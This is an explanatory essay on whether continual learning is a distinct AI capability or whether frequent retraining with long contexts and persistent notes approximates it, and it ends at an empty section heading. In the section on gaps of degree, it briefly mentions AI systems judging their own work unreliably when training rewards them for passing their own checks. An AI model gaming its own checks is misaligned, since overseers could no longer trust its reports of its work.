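# Is continual learning a separate dimension of AI capability, or does frequent retraining approximate it?

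## How language models learn, and what continual learning would add

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Developers normally stop adjusting them when they release a model, so a model that has done the same job ten thousand times still has the weights it had on the first day. People, by contrast, keep learning while they work. Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to do the same, so that its own experience while in use causes lasting changes in what it knows or can do.

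Researchers disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters. Transformer's magazine article *Teaching AI to learn* cites the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who considers that lack a major bottleneck on the way to general intelligence. The article also quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects further scaling of present systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". The disagreement is partly about how developers make and replace models and partly about what counts as learning.

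### From pretraining to replacement

A language model is first pretrained, starting from random weights. The developer feeds the network a very large body of text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training program computes the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can reproduce grammar, facts and programming languages, although nobody programmed any of these into it.

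Post-training adjusts the same weights for a narrower purpose. The developer may train the network on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers, or on tasks whose results a program can check. Anthropic (2026) reports that it pretrained Claude Opus 5.5 on large and varied datasets, then did substantial post-training to make it a useful assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. The training data included public online sources, public and private datasets, text generated by other models, and user data. So some of what happens in deployment, when a released model does work for users, reaches the weights of a later model.

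*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the path to release as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the weights, so users get the same model that safety testers examine. Every conversation starts from those weights, and a user's praise or corrections do not alter them.

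The model can still adapt within a conversation. Its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, is long in current models. OpenAI's specifications page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, about a dozen novels by Transformer's estimate. If a user explains the rules of an unfamiliar card game, the model can play it a minute later. Improvement that comes from information in the window, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. It ends with the conversation. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that someone who writes a paper with a language model and later wants help with a follow-up has to put the first paper into the context again, unless the system kept notes.

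Eventually the developer produces a new version, either from scratch or by training an existing model further. Both count as retraining. The developer retires old versions as new ones arrive. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated September 2025, at the end of November 2026 and recommended Sonnet 5.5 in its place.

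New model versions come out often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model's release date as 1 September 2026 and its earliest retirement date as exactly one year later. If the earliest retirement dates for Opus models in Anthropic's retirement table are also one year after release, five of those models, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, came out between 5 February and 22 September 2026, six to ten weeks apart.

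A new version does not necessarily contain newer information, however, so it helps to distinguish the update interval (the time between the data cut-offs of successive versions) from the release delay (the time from a version's data cut-off to its release). Fable 5.1 has training data up to June 2026, which makes its release delay two to three months. Its successor, Fable 5.2, seems to have come out on 9 November (again inferring from the retirement date), yet Anthropic also lists its cut-off as June 2026. The two releases are ten weeks apart, but the update interval between them is roughly zero. Fable 5.2 may well be the better model, but it has little or no newer information.

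### Whether a system learns, and how well

*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a six-part series of posts from 2026 on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes whether an agent is a continual learner from how effective it is as one. An agent, here a language model that takes actions such as running code, is a continual learner if it undergoes "persistent updates during deployment", which is more or less a yes-or-no criterion. Its effectiveness is a matter of degree and depends on how constantly the updates happen, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and abilities from them, and how well it retains the abilities it already had.

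Efficiency here mostly means sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. A new employee who sends an invoice to the wrong department will probably not need to make the same mistake fifty more times to learn from it. Changing a model's weights carries a particular risk of losing old abilities, because training a network on new material can severely damage what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

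The word "persistent" excludes some systems that improve by changing their own weights. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (Rio Times, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly, without training. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. A system run this way would not be a continual learner, however much it improved within a session.

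A system can also fail in the opposite way, by saving everything without improving. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes deployed systems that accumulate logs and documents but often perform no better after 500 days than on the first day. Storing records that never affect later work should not count as learning, so learning has to change what the system knows or can do. The change also has to come from the system's own experience. If an engineer reads the logs and writes the assistant a page of instructions, the assistant may improve, but the engineer did most of the learning.

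Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, defines continual learning partly by how well a system learns. The learning must be sample-efficient, happen online (while the system is in operation), and stay stable over long horizons. The system must also revise what it has retained when new evidence arrives. An agent that keeps notes but uses them poorly passes the LessWrong test and fails Asawa's. The LessWrong test is more convenient for comparing systems because weak learners also pass it, and how well they learn can then be measured separately.

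### Where experience can be stored

The LessWrong sequence lists five parts of an agent that can receive lasting updates:

- The weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.
- The context window. An agent can keep the record of its earlier attempts in view and consult it on the next task, for as long as the session lasts and the window has room.
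- Persistent notes, that is, files or memory entries that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones. The sequence's example is CLAUDE.md, a file in which a coding agent can keep what it has found out about a project.
- The surrounding program, often called the scaffold. This is ordinary software that calls the model, decides what text goes into its context and acts on what comes out. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which The Rio Times mentions as a forerunner of the weight-editing experiment, is a system by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues that rewrites its own code.
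- Tools. An agent that has worked out how to extract monthly sales figures can save the procedure as a script and run it from then on.

A single agent can use several of these at once. They differ in how long the stored experience lasts and how easily people can inspect it. A person can read a note or a script, but a change spread over billions of weights is very hard to interpret.

### The dispute changes with the definition

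If persistent notes count as continual learning, it already exists. The LessWrong sequence describes files such as CLAUDE.md as early forms of it. Gradient Flow also defines it broadly, as a deployed system turning its experience into lasting improvement through memory, revised instructions or changed weights. Under such a definition, the open question is how strong the learning is and can become.

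Continual learning is rare if it requires changes to a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies this requirement and explicitly excludes memory features. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks the name up, and its weights don't change. Transformer makes the same point by comparing Claude to the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* describes the weights and the context window as two large stores of memory with no path from one to the other.

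The narrow definition makes sense for the Oxford group's concern with safety evaluations, because an evaluator needs to know where a model stores what it learns. Anyone can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. A regulator who asks whether last year's test still describes this year's model therefore has reason to watch the weights most closely, although notes can also change behaviour.

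An employer who wants to know whether the assistant will repeat last week's mistake has less reason to care where the correction is stored. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could give a system that functions as if it were learning on the job, without a breakthrough in updating weights. The LessWrong sequence is more doubtful, and argues that there is a strong case that some parts of effective continual learning need weight updates, because language models handle many interrelated details in their context poorly. Experiments can address this disagreement, but a weights-only definition would settle it in advance by excluding notes. The broad definition is therefore better for comparing retraining with learning on the job, provided that anyone who means only changes to the weights says so.

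### An assistant's first six months at a company

Suppose a wholesale company gives its analysts and programmers an AI assistant at the start of January. The assistant runs on a recent model with fixed weights, and it can query the company's database and edit the company's code.

In January an analyst asks for the total order amount for each customer, an example Asawa also uses. The assistant needs several exploratory queries to learn that customers and orders are in separate tables, which column links them, and what is unusual about the company's data. For example, amounts might be in cents, and cancelled orders might stay in the table with an undocumented status code. A human data engineer learns these facts once and uses them for every later question, but an assistant that starts afresh each time has to rediscover them. Such local knowledge is specific to one user, organisation or project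 and absent from general training data.

In February, the programmers start correcting the assistant to follow their conventions for naming and testing, and the head of finance tells it to show returns separately. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a frozen coding assistant repeats the same mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections. To do better, this assistant must remember each correction and judge where it applies, since a rule from the head of finance may not apply to a report for the warehouse.

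In March the programmers adopt a software library released after the model's data cut-off. This knowledge is new to the assistant but not local, because documentation and examples are on the public internet, where any AI developer can collect them for the next training run.

In April the company moves to a new database. Some columns disappear, others are renamed, and date formats change. Much of what the assistant learned in January is now wrong, and queries that rely on it fail. Other things it learned are still true, such as the fact that the largest customer orders through three subsidiaries. The assistant has to discard what is outdated and keep the rest. Storing more notes will not help if it keeps relying on the outdated ones.

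By May, the assistant has forecast orders for several regions, and the actual figures are in. An attentive analyst would notice that the forecasts for one region always run high, trace this to a sales office that enters orders before customers confirm them, and look for the same habit elsewhere. No document or colleague has stated this lesson, so the assistant would have to infer it from a handful of outcomes and recognise the next case where it applies. This is closer to learning a skill than a fact, and the LessWrong sequence finds this kind of learning weak or missing in present agents.

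In June the developer releases a new version and the company switches to it. The new model may write better code and know the library from March. Notes and scripts from the past five months carry over as files, and their value depends on how well the new model uses them. If the assistant had stored its experience in the old model's weights, the company could not simply copy those changes into the new model. Someone would have to train the new model on whatever records remained.

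### Two questions to keep apart

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a developer that collects records of its coding agent's successful work, trains the next model on them and releases a new version every month. The article accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but argues that it isn't continual learning. By the definition above, that is correct, because the change happens in the developer's training run and reaches users as a different model. A separate and more practical question is whether retraining, together with long context windows and persistent notes, would give the company in June the same results as an assistant that had learned on the job.

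The other question is whether forecasts based on a general capability index need a further variable for continual learning, or whether the index already reflects it. Such an index gives each model one score computed from many benchmarks, and a forecaster can extend the trend in those scores. On Anthropic's index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 169.12 and Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93.

Knowing whether retraining reproduces the effects of continual learning does not settle whether continual learning is a separate dimension. Retraining may reproduce everything the company wants, but two developers whose models have the same score can still differ in how often they update their models and how long they take to release each update. A forecast of what the assistant can do in its sixth month would then need those figures as well as the score, and it would fail if new versions stopped arriving. Retraining might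 instead be a poor substitute for learning on the job. But if models with higher scores also learned more from experience, in a stable proportion, the forecaster could use the score alone to predict how much a model would learn.

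## The case that frequent retraining is enough

People who think frequent retraining is enough expect upgrades like the wholesale company's in June to keep coming. They consider fixed weights a minor drawback because a better model arrives every few months and the current one can save new information to files.

Some arguments imply that frequent retraining is enough by itself. Most people on this side defend a more modest claim, that it is enough if the system also has a long context window and persistent notes. Some objections to the stronger claim, such as that public training data leaves out a company's private habits, do not apply to the modest one.

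### New versions by themselves

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a good argument for relying on new versions alone, although he does not do so himself. In an interview with Patel on 13 February 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), he said that broad training might be enough to make models better at everything. A pretrained model already has more knowledge of samurai, baseball and electronic filters than he does, and it keeps the skills it learned in training. New employees spend months learning partly because they start out knowing so little. A model trained on a wide enough range of work would have less left to learn.

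The argument depends on models handling tasks they weren't trained on. Amodei recalls giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data, though nobody had trained it on that list. He says Anthropic now trains models on many practical tasks to build general ability rather than to cover every skill a job might need.

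In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel draws the opposite lesson from this kind of training. He describes companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel, and doubts anyone would need these if AI that learns like a human were close. He agrees that it makes sense to teach common skills once, during training, but thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to a job.

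Local facts are harder to handle by releasing new versions alone. No amount of general training will teach a model that one wholesaler records amounts in cents, so the developer would have to get that fact somehow. Commenting on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, the person who runs the website Gwern.net suggests publishing such facts. If people keep their documentation on public pages that developers collect for training, each new model will start with more information about their work. But the commenter gives May 2025 as the data cut-off of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Its training data could include his older essays but not his recent style manual.

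Most companies would not publish their database quirks, and another commenter points out that businesses cannot let developers train on all their internal use. New versions alone could therefore teach the assistant the software library from March, but probably not the table structure it worked out in January.

### Handing notes to the next model

*Prosaic Continual Learning* fills this gap with notes, using only methods that already exist (hence "prosaic"). While doing a task, a model may take in a dozen novels' worth of information, all within its context window. When it finishes, it writes two kinds of text. Memories are short notes that every later session will have in its context, such as a company's preference for German or the location of a folder. Documentation is a much longer account of what the model did and learned, kept on disk for later sessions to consult when needed. The wholesale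 assistant might keep "amounts are in cents" as a memory and put the full description of the tables in the documentation.

When the developer releases a new version, that version inherits both kinds of text and starts by improving and compressing them. It is also more capable, because the developer has trained it in the usual way. According to the post, notes give a model the right information, but greater intelligence has to wait for the next model. The author thinks this wait is tolerable because adult humans do not become more intelligent either, however much they learn, and new models arrive far faster than evolution changes people.

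Writing good notes is difficult because the model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy would lack, then predict how the copy will respond to a short note about it. The post concedes that current models do this only moderately well. Some store irrelevant memories, and others bring up notes where they don't apply.

The post therefore sketches a way to train the skill. After a model finishes a training task, it writes notes, and a new copy attempts another task with those notes in its context. The training program rewards the model for the combined results, minus a small penalty for the length of the notes. The author's rough guess is that the next task should be similar to the previous one 89% of the time, unrelated 10% of the time and identical 1% of the time. The unrelated tasks teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Nobody had tested this particular scheme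 when the post appeared, but it needs no new kind of training.

### Fifty days of memories

Memories take up room in the context window, so they eventually fill it. The post works through an example with a window of 1 million tokens, of which the current task needs 500,000. The model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each:

(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

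In the example, the next version arrives about fifty days later. It compresses the old memories and perhaps has a longer window, which might make room for another fifty days. The documentation is on disk, so it doesn't count towards the limit.

These numbers are hypothetical, meant to show how much room there is, and are presented as a kind of worst case. Many memories could just point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, the same space would last 500 days.

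The handover is more demanding than the first fifty days. If the window stays the same size and the new model halves the inherited memories, they still take up 250,000 tokens, which leaves room for only 25 more days at the original rate. A full fifty days would require a window of 1.25 million tokens.

The example can be extended over many releases. If every new version shrinks all inherited memories to a fraction *c* of their length, and the window never grows, the memories will always fit as long as releases are no more than 50 × (1 − *c*) days apart. If each version halves them, the limit is 25 days. Anthropic's recent Opus models seem to have come out six to ten weeks apart. At six weeks, each new model would have to shrink the memories to 16% of their length. At ten weeks, the memories would overflow the window before the next model arrived, however well each model compressed them. But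 if the memories grew by 1,000 tokens a day, even a ten-week gap would require shrinking them by only 14%.

So the scheme depends mostly on how selective the model is about what it keeps permanently in its context window. Repeated compression also shortens a lesson from the first month with every release, unless the model moves it to the documentation. The lesson then takes up no room in the window, but the model has to know when to look for it.

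Software can help with looking things up. One commenter on the post recommends Recursive Language Models, a method in which a program stores a long text and the model writes code to search it instead of reading it directly. The model can also call itself on separate pieces of the text. According to the commenter, the paper that introduced the method reports large improvements on long texts. With GPT-5, the median cost was about the same as without the method, but the runs took several times longer.

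### When the interval shrinks to an hour

In a footnote, the post extends its argument to a case where the fifty days between models shrink to a day or an hour and the notes become denser. As far as the author can tell, the process is then functionally identical to continual learning.

The footnote also makes the comparison in reverse, starting with a system that learns in its weights. Such a system might first hold new information in a temporary store, as people seem to, which would help keep private details out of the weights. Every hour, a training run would add the relevant lessons from the past hour to a copy of the model, and the copy would replace the original. Users would see a model that learns, but its developer could describe the same process as a very fast release schedule.

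If this is right, retraining and continual learning differ in degree, and the practical question is how often a model must be retrained for a given job. But frequent retraining alone doesn't make the two equivalent, since a developer could release a model every hour without ever training it on what the wholesaler's assistant had found out.

### Why not put the lessons in the weights?

Frequent releases also make it less attractive to store local lessons in a model's weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in February 2026 that anyone who does this has to start over every few months or stay one model behind. In his view, models already learn continuously in the sense that each release is better than the last. He expected skills (reusable instructions that an agent can load) and context to solve the rest, and thought this would be clear within the year.

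If the wholesale company spent six months training its own copy of an Opus model, around three newer ones might come out in the meantime. It would then have to choose between a model that knows the company and one that is better at nearly everything else. The software engineer Sean Goedecke compares upgrading in this situation to replacing an engineer with a smarter one every six months. He asks whether a company that had been teaching GPT-4o all this time would switch to GPT-5.3-Codex, even though it should.

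Most of the objection would disappear if training each new model on the company's records were cheap and reliable. Goedecke thinks it is currently neither, because people constantly have to intervene in the training. *Prosaic Continual Learning* adds that giving each customer a separate set of weights could make the model more expensive to run, because one set of chips can process many customers' requests together when they share the same weights.

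The economist Samuel Hammond reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. As long as companies release smarter base models every few months, he wrote, continual learning may not add much to what models can learn in context. He also saw advantages in doing without it, because a model that forms lasting memories of its users' data raises privacy problems, and an AI with its own history of experience might have a stronger claim to moral consideration.

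### How much a model can learn from its context

Hammond's argument depends on in-context learning being real learning, and he gives a technical reason to think it is. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache and uses them to process later tokens. These stored results make the model behave as if its weights had changed, though they stay the same. In simple cases, Hammond writes, a single layer of the network does something close to one step of training. This explains how a model can pick up a pattern from a few examples, but it doesn't show that a model can build up months of expertise in the same way.

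Amodei describes in-context learning as somewhat weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job. He says a million tokens is a lot and would take him days or weeks to read. He told Patel that broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he wasn't certain. He was more confident that they would provide a large part of it and could generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

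A million tokens is still much less than six months of work. If a person reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, a million tokens covers 25 days, and six months takes about 7 million. Patel raised this in the interview and added that people report worse results when contexts get very long. Amodei replied that longer contexts are an engineering problem, mainly fitting the stored results into the chips' memory. He added that quality may suffer when developers train a model on short contexts and then offer it with long ones.

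Amodei's main example is coding. A programmer may need six months to understand a large codebase, whereas a model can read it into its context and start work. He says unfamiliarity with the codebase is not one of the main complaints he sees about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is some evidence that unfamiliarity is not a serious problem, but people for whom it is may have stopped using the product or never started.

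Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reported a similar experience in February 2026. He said that when he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through earlier projects on his computer for similar problems. It might notice, for instance, that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before, and plan for that step in the new project. Ball compares this to what a software engineer learns over weeks or months on the job, and says it made him think the lack of continual learning was easier to address than he had realised. This is one user's impression, but in his account the model applied a lesson from one project to another without any change to its weights.

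Patel objected that programmers are unusually lucky because the code itself is a detailed external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that this concedes his point, because it means the model got from the code everything a human would have had to learn on the job. Mowshowitz, commenting on the interview, agreed that other professions have written less down but thought they could start writing more down. He bet that Opus 4.6, with copious notes and as much human attention as a new video editor gets over six months, could learn most of an editor's tasks. He added that people would be using a newer model by then anyway.

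Nathan Lambert had already taken this side in August 2025, in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his reply to an earlier essay by Patel. He argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expects scaling to produce something that resembles human learning, through better reasoning and much more context, and he predicted that this would start to seem magical within about 18 months. Lambert does think researchers will eventually solve continual learning, but he expects the result to be a new type of AI rather than a refinement of the current one.

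Amodei also expects a solution. Transformer quotes him as saying in August 2025 that the problem may be less difficult than it seems, and he told Patel that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. But he told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that he was sceptical of the need for continual learning, and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to make AI systems safer.

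### What the view has to assume

The first assumption is that notes are good enough to last until the next version. Between January and June, the wholesale assistant has only its original abilities and whatever it wrote down. If it records the wrong things, or fails to correct its notes after the company changes its database in April, the June release comes too late to help with the work done in May. *Prosaic Continual Learning* replies that models haven't been smart enough so far, and that note-taking should improve along with general intelligence. Experiments on whether systems improve with practice can test this prediction.

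This approach also depends on developers continuing to release new versions. If releases stopped, the notes would survive, but general ability would stop improving, and the notes would eventually outgrow a fixed context window. Continuing takes a great deal of money and computing power. Fortune (2026) reported from the Patel interview that Amodei spends comparatively cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

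However, a halt in progress would not necessarily leave users without options. One commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines developers specialising a model in layers, first for law, then for one country's law, then for a single firm and its departments. He thinks developers do this only to a limited degree today because general models improve so quickly that the effort is hardly worthwhile, but it would become worthwhile if progress stalled.

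The remaining assumption is that few lessons are both local and hard to put into words. A general lesson can reach the next model through training, and a local one can go into the notes if someone can express it. Neither route works for something like a feel for which of the finance department's urgent requests are really urgent.

In the comments on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the author and a critic argued about this using chess as an example. The author said that Claude can already play a made-up game to some extent after reading the rules and some sample games, and that notes on its mistakes should help the next copy play better. The critic agreed that a model can learn rules this way, but did not agree that it can reach the level of the best human players from a similar amount of material. He thought a project's new theory or a worker's tacit skills are more like mastering chess than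 like knowing its rules.

In reply to a similar objection, the author said that people may need to absorb skills only because they can hold so few things in mind at once, about ten by the post's estimate. A person reads perhaps 10 words a second and a model perhaps 100,000, so for a model, reading notes may be closer to remembering. If so, notes could work for many more lessons than human experience suggests. But fast reading helps only with lessons that someone has written down, and it doesn't guarantee that a model can use a thousand notes together as fluently as an expert uses a skill.

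## The case that learning on the job is a separate ability

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) doubts that written notes can pass on a skill. A child learns to play the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a school where every student gets a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student ever learns the saxophone this way, even though the notes get better with each failure. Patel thinks people are stuck with this method when they teach language models, because every session starts from the same weights.

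Patel came to this view by trying to use the models. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated the results five out of ten, which impressed him, but the models did not improve with practice the way his human editors did. The editors noticed small things about what the audience liked and adjusted how they worked, without anyone designing a training programme for each part of the job. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements, and less because of their raw intelligence. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him that continual learning is important.

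Models learn something during a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them and shows it his version, its suggestions improve. The model loses that feel for his style by the next session. A summary preserves part of it. But Claude Code, which condenses long sessions into summaries, would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects worse losses outside software, where less of the work is text.

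The saxophone example makes the problem look harder than it is in much office work, because playing is a physical skill and the students in the story are beginners. A good clarinettist could learn quite a lot about playing the saxophone from someone else's notes, and a language model starting a job is usually more like the clarinettist than the beginner.

Patel's December 2025 essay gives an example closer to ordinary work. A biologist told him that she had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel objects that the model would have to learn how macrophages look on slides prepared the way this lab prepares them, and that the lab's next small task would need another training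 run. When a person does these tasks, the employer doesn't have to build a training pipeline for each one.

### A gap of degree

A model could in principle practise as the editors did. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Patel considers a model that turns a user's feedback into practice problems and trains itself on them, but he thinks this would be very hard to build and might not work for many kinds of task.

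Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied the same month that the difference between this and human learning is one of degree. *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, a post in the LessWrong sequence that collects experts' opinions, quotes his reply. Greenblatt guesses that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they judge the result themselves, and then updating, much as reinforcement learning does. AI systems judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for passing their own checks, and they learn less from each experience. Greenblatt considers both weaknesses "more like quantitative than qualitative issues" and says that both are improving.

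He may be right about this, but a forecast might still need to treat learning separately. Electric cars differ only in degree in both speed and range, but you can't work out a car's range from its speed. Learning needs separate treatment if it doesn't rise along with a model's other abilities. Greenblatt himself distinguishes the intelligence that shows up over short feedback loops, as in an IQ test, from the kind that shows up over long ones. He thinks the two are closely correlated in people, but that AI systems are relatively worse at the second.

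The gap is also large by his own estimate. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. If models learned as efficiently as the best human learners, with about the same computation, he thinks they would be vastly superhuman almost at once. He expects developers to automate AI research before then by using substitutes for efficient learning. They can build many practice environments, use a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and train a skill once and share it with every copy of the model.

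### Tasks that nobody can replay

In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that these substitutes will not reach much of the economy. He begins with the developers' case for them, which resembles Amodei's argument for long contexts and broad training. In this version, the models train on millions of tasks with checkable results. They may be a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but the developer only has to train a model once for it to be used in billions of sessions.

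His doubt comes from models that operate a computer by clicking and typing, which have improved more slowly than models that write code even though their results are easy to check, since an order either goes through or it doesn't. Patel mentions that these models see less high-quality visual data in training and that video fills the context window quickly, but he puts more weight on how hard it is to repeat the same task many times. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository and have them all try to build the same missing feature, but it can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel calls this capacity for mass repetition "grindability".

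Developers can get around the checkout problem by building imitations of common websites and programs, and Patel expects this to become much easier as models get better at coding. But nobody can build an imitation of founding a company or winning an election that is good enough to learn from. These tasks involve the outside world, results may take years, and the learner can't go back and change one decision to see what would have happened.

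Suppose one decision raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. With *n* campaigns that include the decision and *n* that don't, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is about √(0.5 ÷ *n*). The five-point difference is twice that error when *n* is 800, so it takes about 1,600 campaigns to detect the effect with any confidence from wins and losses alone. A simulator could replay the race that many times, but a campaign manager will see a few dozen campaigns at most. She can learn from so few because she can also look at which districts moved, what voters said at the door and which of her predictions failed. Patel thinks such fields require this sample efficiency.

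A commenter on Patel's December essay suggests that retraining could substitute for learning on the job. A developer with tens of thousands of copies of a model at work could collect their experience, notice which skills they lack, build training environments for those skills and update the model. Even if the copies needed a thousand times as much data as a person, together they might learn a new job sooner. The commenter makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because the copies can't each be sent to a different war to gain experience.

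This narrows Patel's argument, because many tasks that nobody can replay still recur in similar form. Courts hear many thousands of small claims every year, for example, and a model that worked on enough of them could learn from the pattern of results. The argument is strongest for events that are both unrepeatable and rare. Even for common events, the developer needs records of what happened and a training method that can use them. Releasing a new model every ten weeks also doesn't shorten the wait for the outcome of a two-year lawsuit.

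Those records come from deployment, and Patel thinks developers are wasting them. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a developer's computing power goes to running models for users, and says this work does little to improve the models. Yet deployment is the only way to learn what happens inside the organisations that use a model and what mistakes it tends to make there. He compares present models to a brilliant graduate student who has studied endless cases but never taken an internship. Anthropic does train on some user data, but a conversation log usually ends before anyone knows whether the advice in it was good.

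Developers could do without this experience if training on checkable tasks made models good at everything else. Patel calls that an open empirical question. He asks whether a model with enough such training could have given Lyndon Johnson advice that improved on his own judgement in his 1948 Senate race, or built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. He cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts do worse with long ones as a hint that the answer is no. If skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, he argues, it will hardly carry over from office exercises to running a business. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was describing an engineering mismatch that developers can reduce by training on longer contexts.

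### Concepts that build on one another

Patel also argues that models have to store what they learn in deployment in their weights. He thinks a store of context that grows with every user would become unmanageable, and that people generalise well partly because they compress what they learn. Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* gives a more detailed reason why context of any length might not be enough.

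The post begins with a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, improving over a million rounds as its weights change. Suppose a network like a language model watches the whole process and learns to imitate it, and its developer then freezes the network's weights. To keep imitating the learner, the network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary results it computes while running. Byrnes considers this impossible. He presents this as a narrow point and warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or could never reach superintelligence.

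In the discussion under the post, Byrnes defends a broader claim with a thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

His argument depends on how language models compute. To produce each token, a model passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. A low layer can use what low layers worked out about earlier text, but it can use the conclusions of higher layers only after the model has written them down as words. The concepts of linear algebra build on each other, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. According to Byrnes, a model that has none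 of these concepts in its weights must work them all out again for each token, and it runs out of layers before it reaches the most advanced ones. Its own notes don't help, because they are more text that it doesn't understand. A human student with the same books would change as she read, so after some weeks she would understand sentences that had meant nothing to her before.

One commenter objects that writing things down removes the limit on layers. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and then use the stored results of reading it much as it would use changed weights. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain explanations, and the model's own would only add another. The commenter replies that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its lower layers can absorb quickly, and to try another when one fails. They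 agree that current models would fail the test, but doubt that automating AI research requires learning this deep, since the field's main concepts are already in the training data.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. He points out that developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models fail more often on unusual private codebases full of interlocking details. Both observations fit his theory, but they also fit the weaker claim that models learn new concepts less well from context than from training. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* takes something like this weaker position, saying that in-context learning probably recombines representations a model already has, and that changing the weights could form new ones.

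The LessWrong sequence cites Byrnes and adds a comparison. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* describes two ways one might get useful scientific ideas today from Talkie, a language model trained only on old text. One is to train it on modern data. The other is to train it to handle a context of 10 million tokens, then fill that context with accounts of modern breakthroughs. The sequence predicts that the first method would work much better.

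That seems likely, but the two versions would differ in how much information they have as well as where they store it. The first Talkie's modern training set would contain far more than 10 million tokens. A fairer test would give both versions the same 10 million tokens, one through training and the other through the context window, and then test both on problems the text doesn't solve.

Even if the weights did better on that test, it would not show that a model has to learn on the job, because training Talkie on modern data is retraining. Byrnes's argument, if it is right, counts against relying on notes and long contexts for new concepts, but the developer's next model could still learn linear algebra from the same textbooks through ordinary training. The difficulty for retraining is that somebody has to invent the concepts first. Byrnes thinks language models can't do this by themselves,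 even if they train on their own output. In his view, a group of them with very long contexts, sealed in a box for the equivalent of a century, would not produce new fields of science. If people keep making the conceptual advances, regular retraining can pass them on to new models. Anyone who forecasts that AI systems will make those advances alone has to assume either that Byrnes is wrong or that some method of updating weights will overcome the problem.

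### How much of a job is like this?

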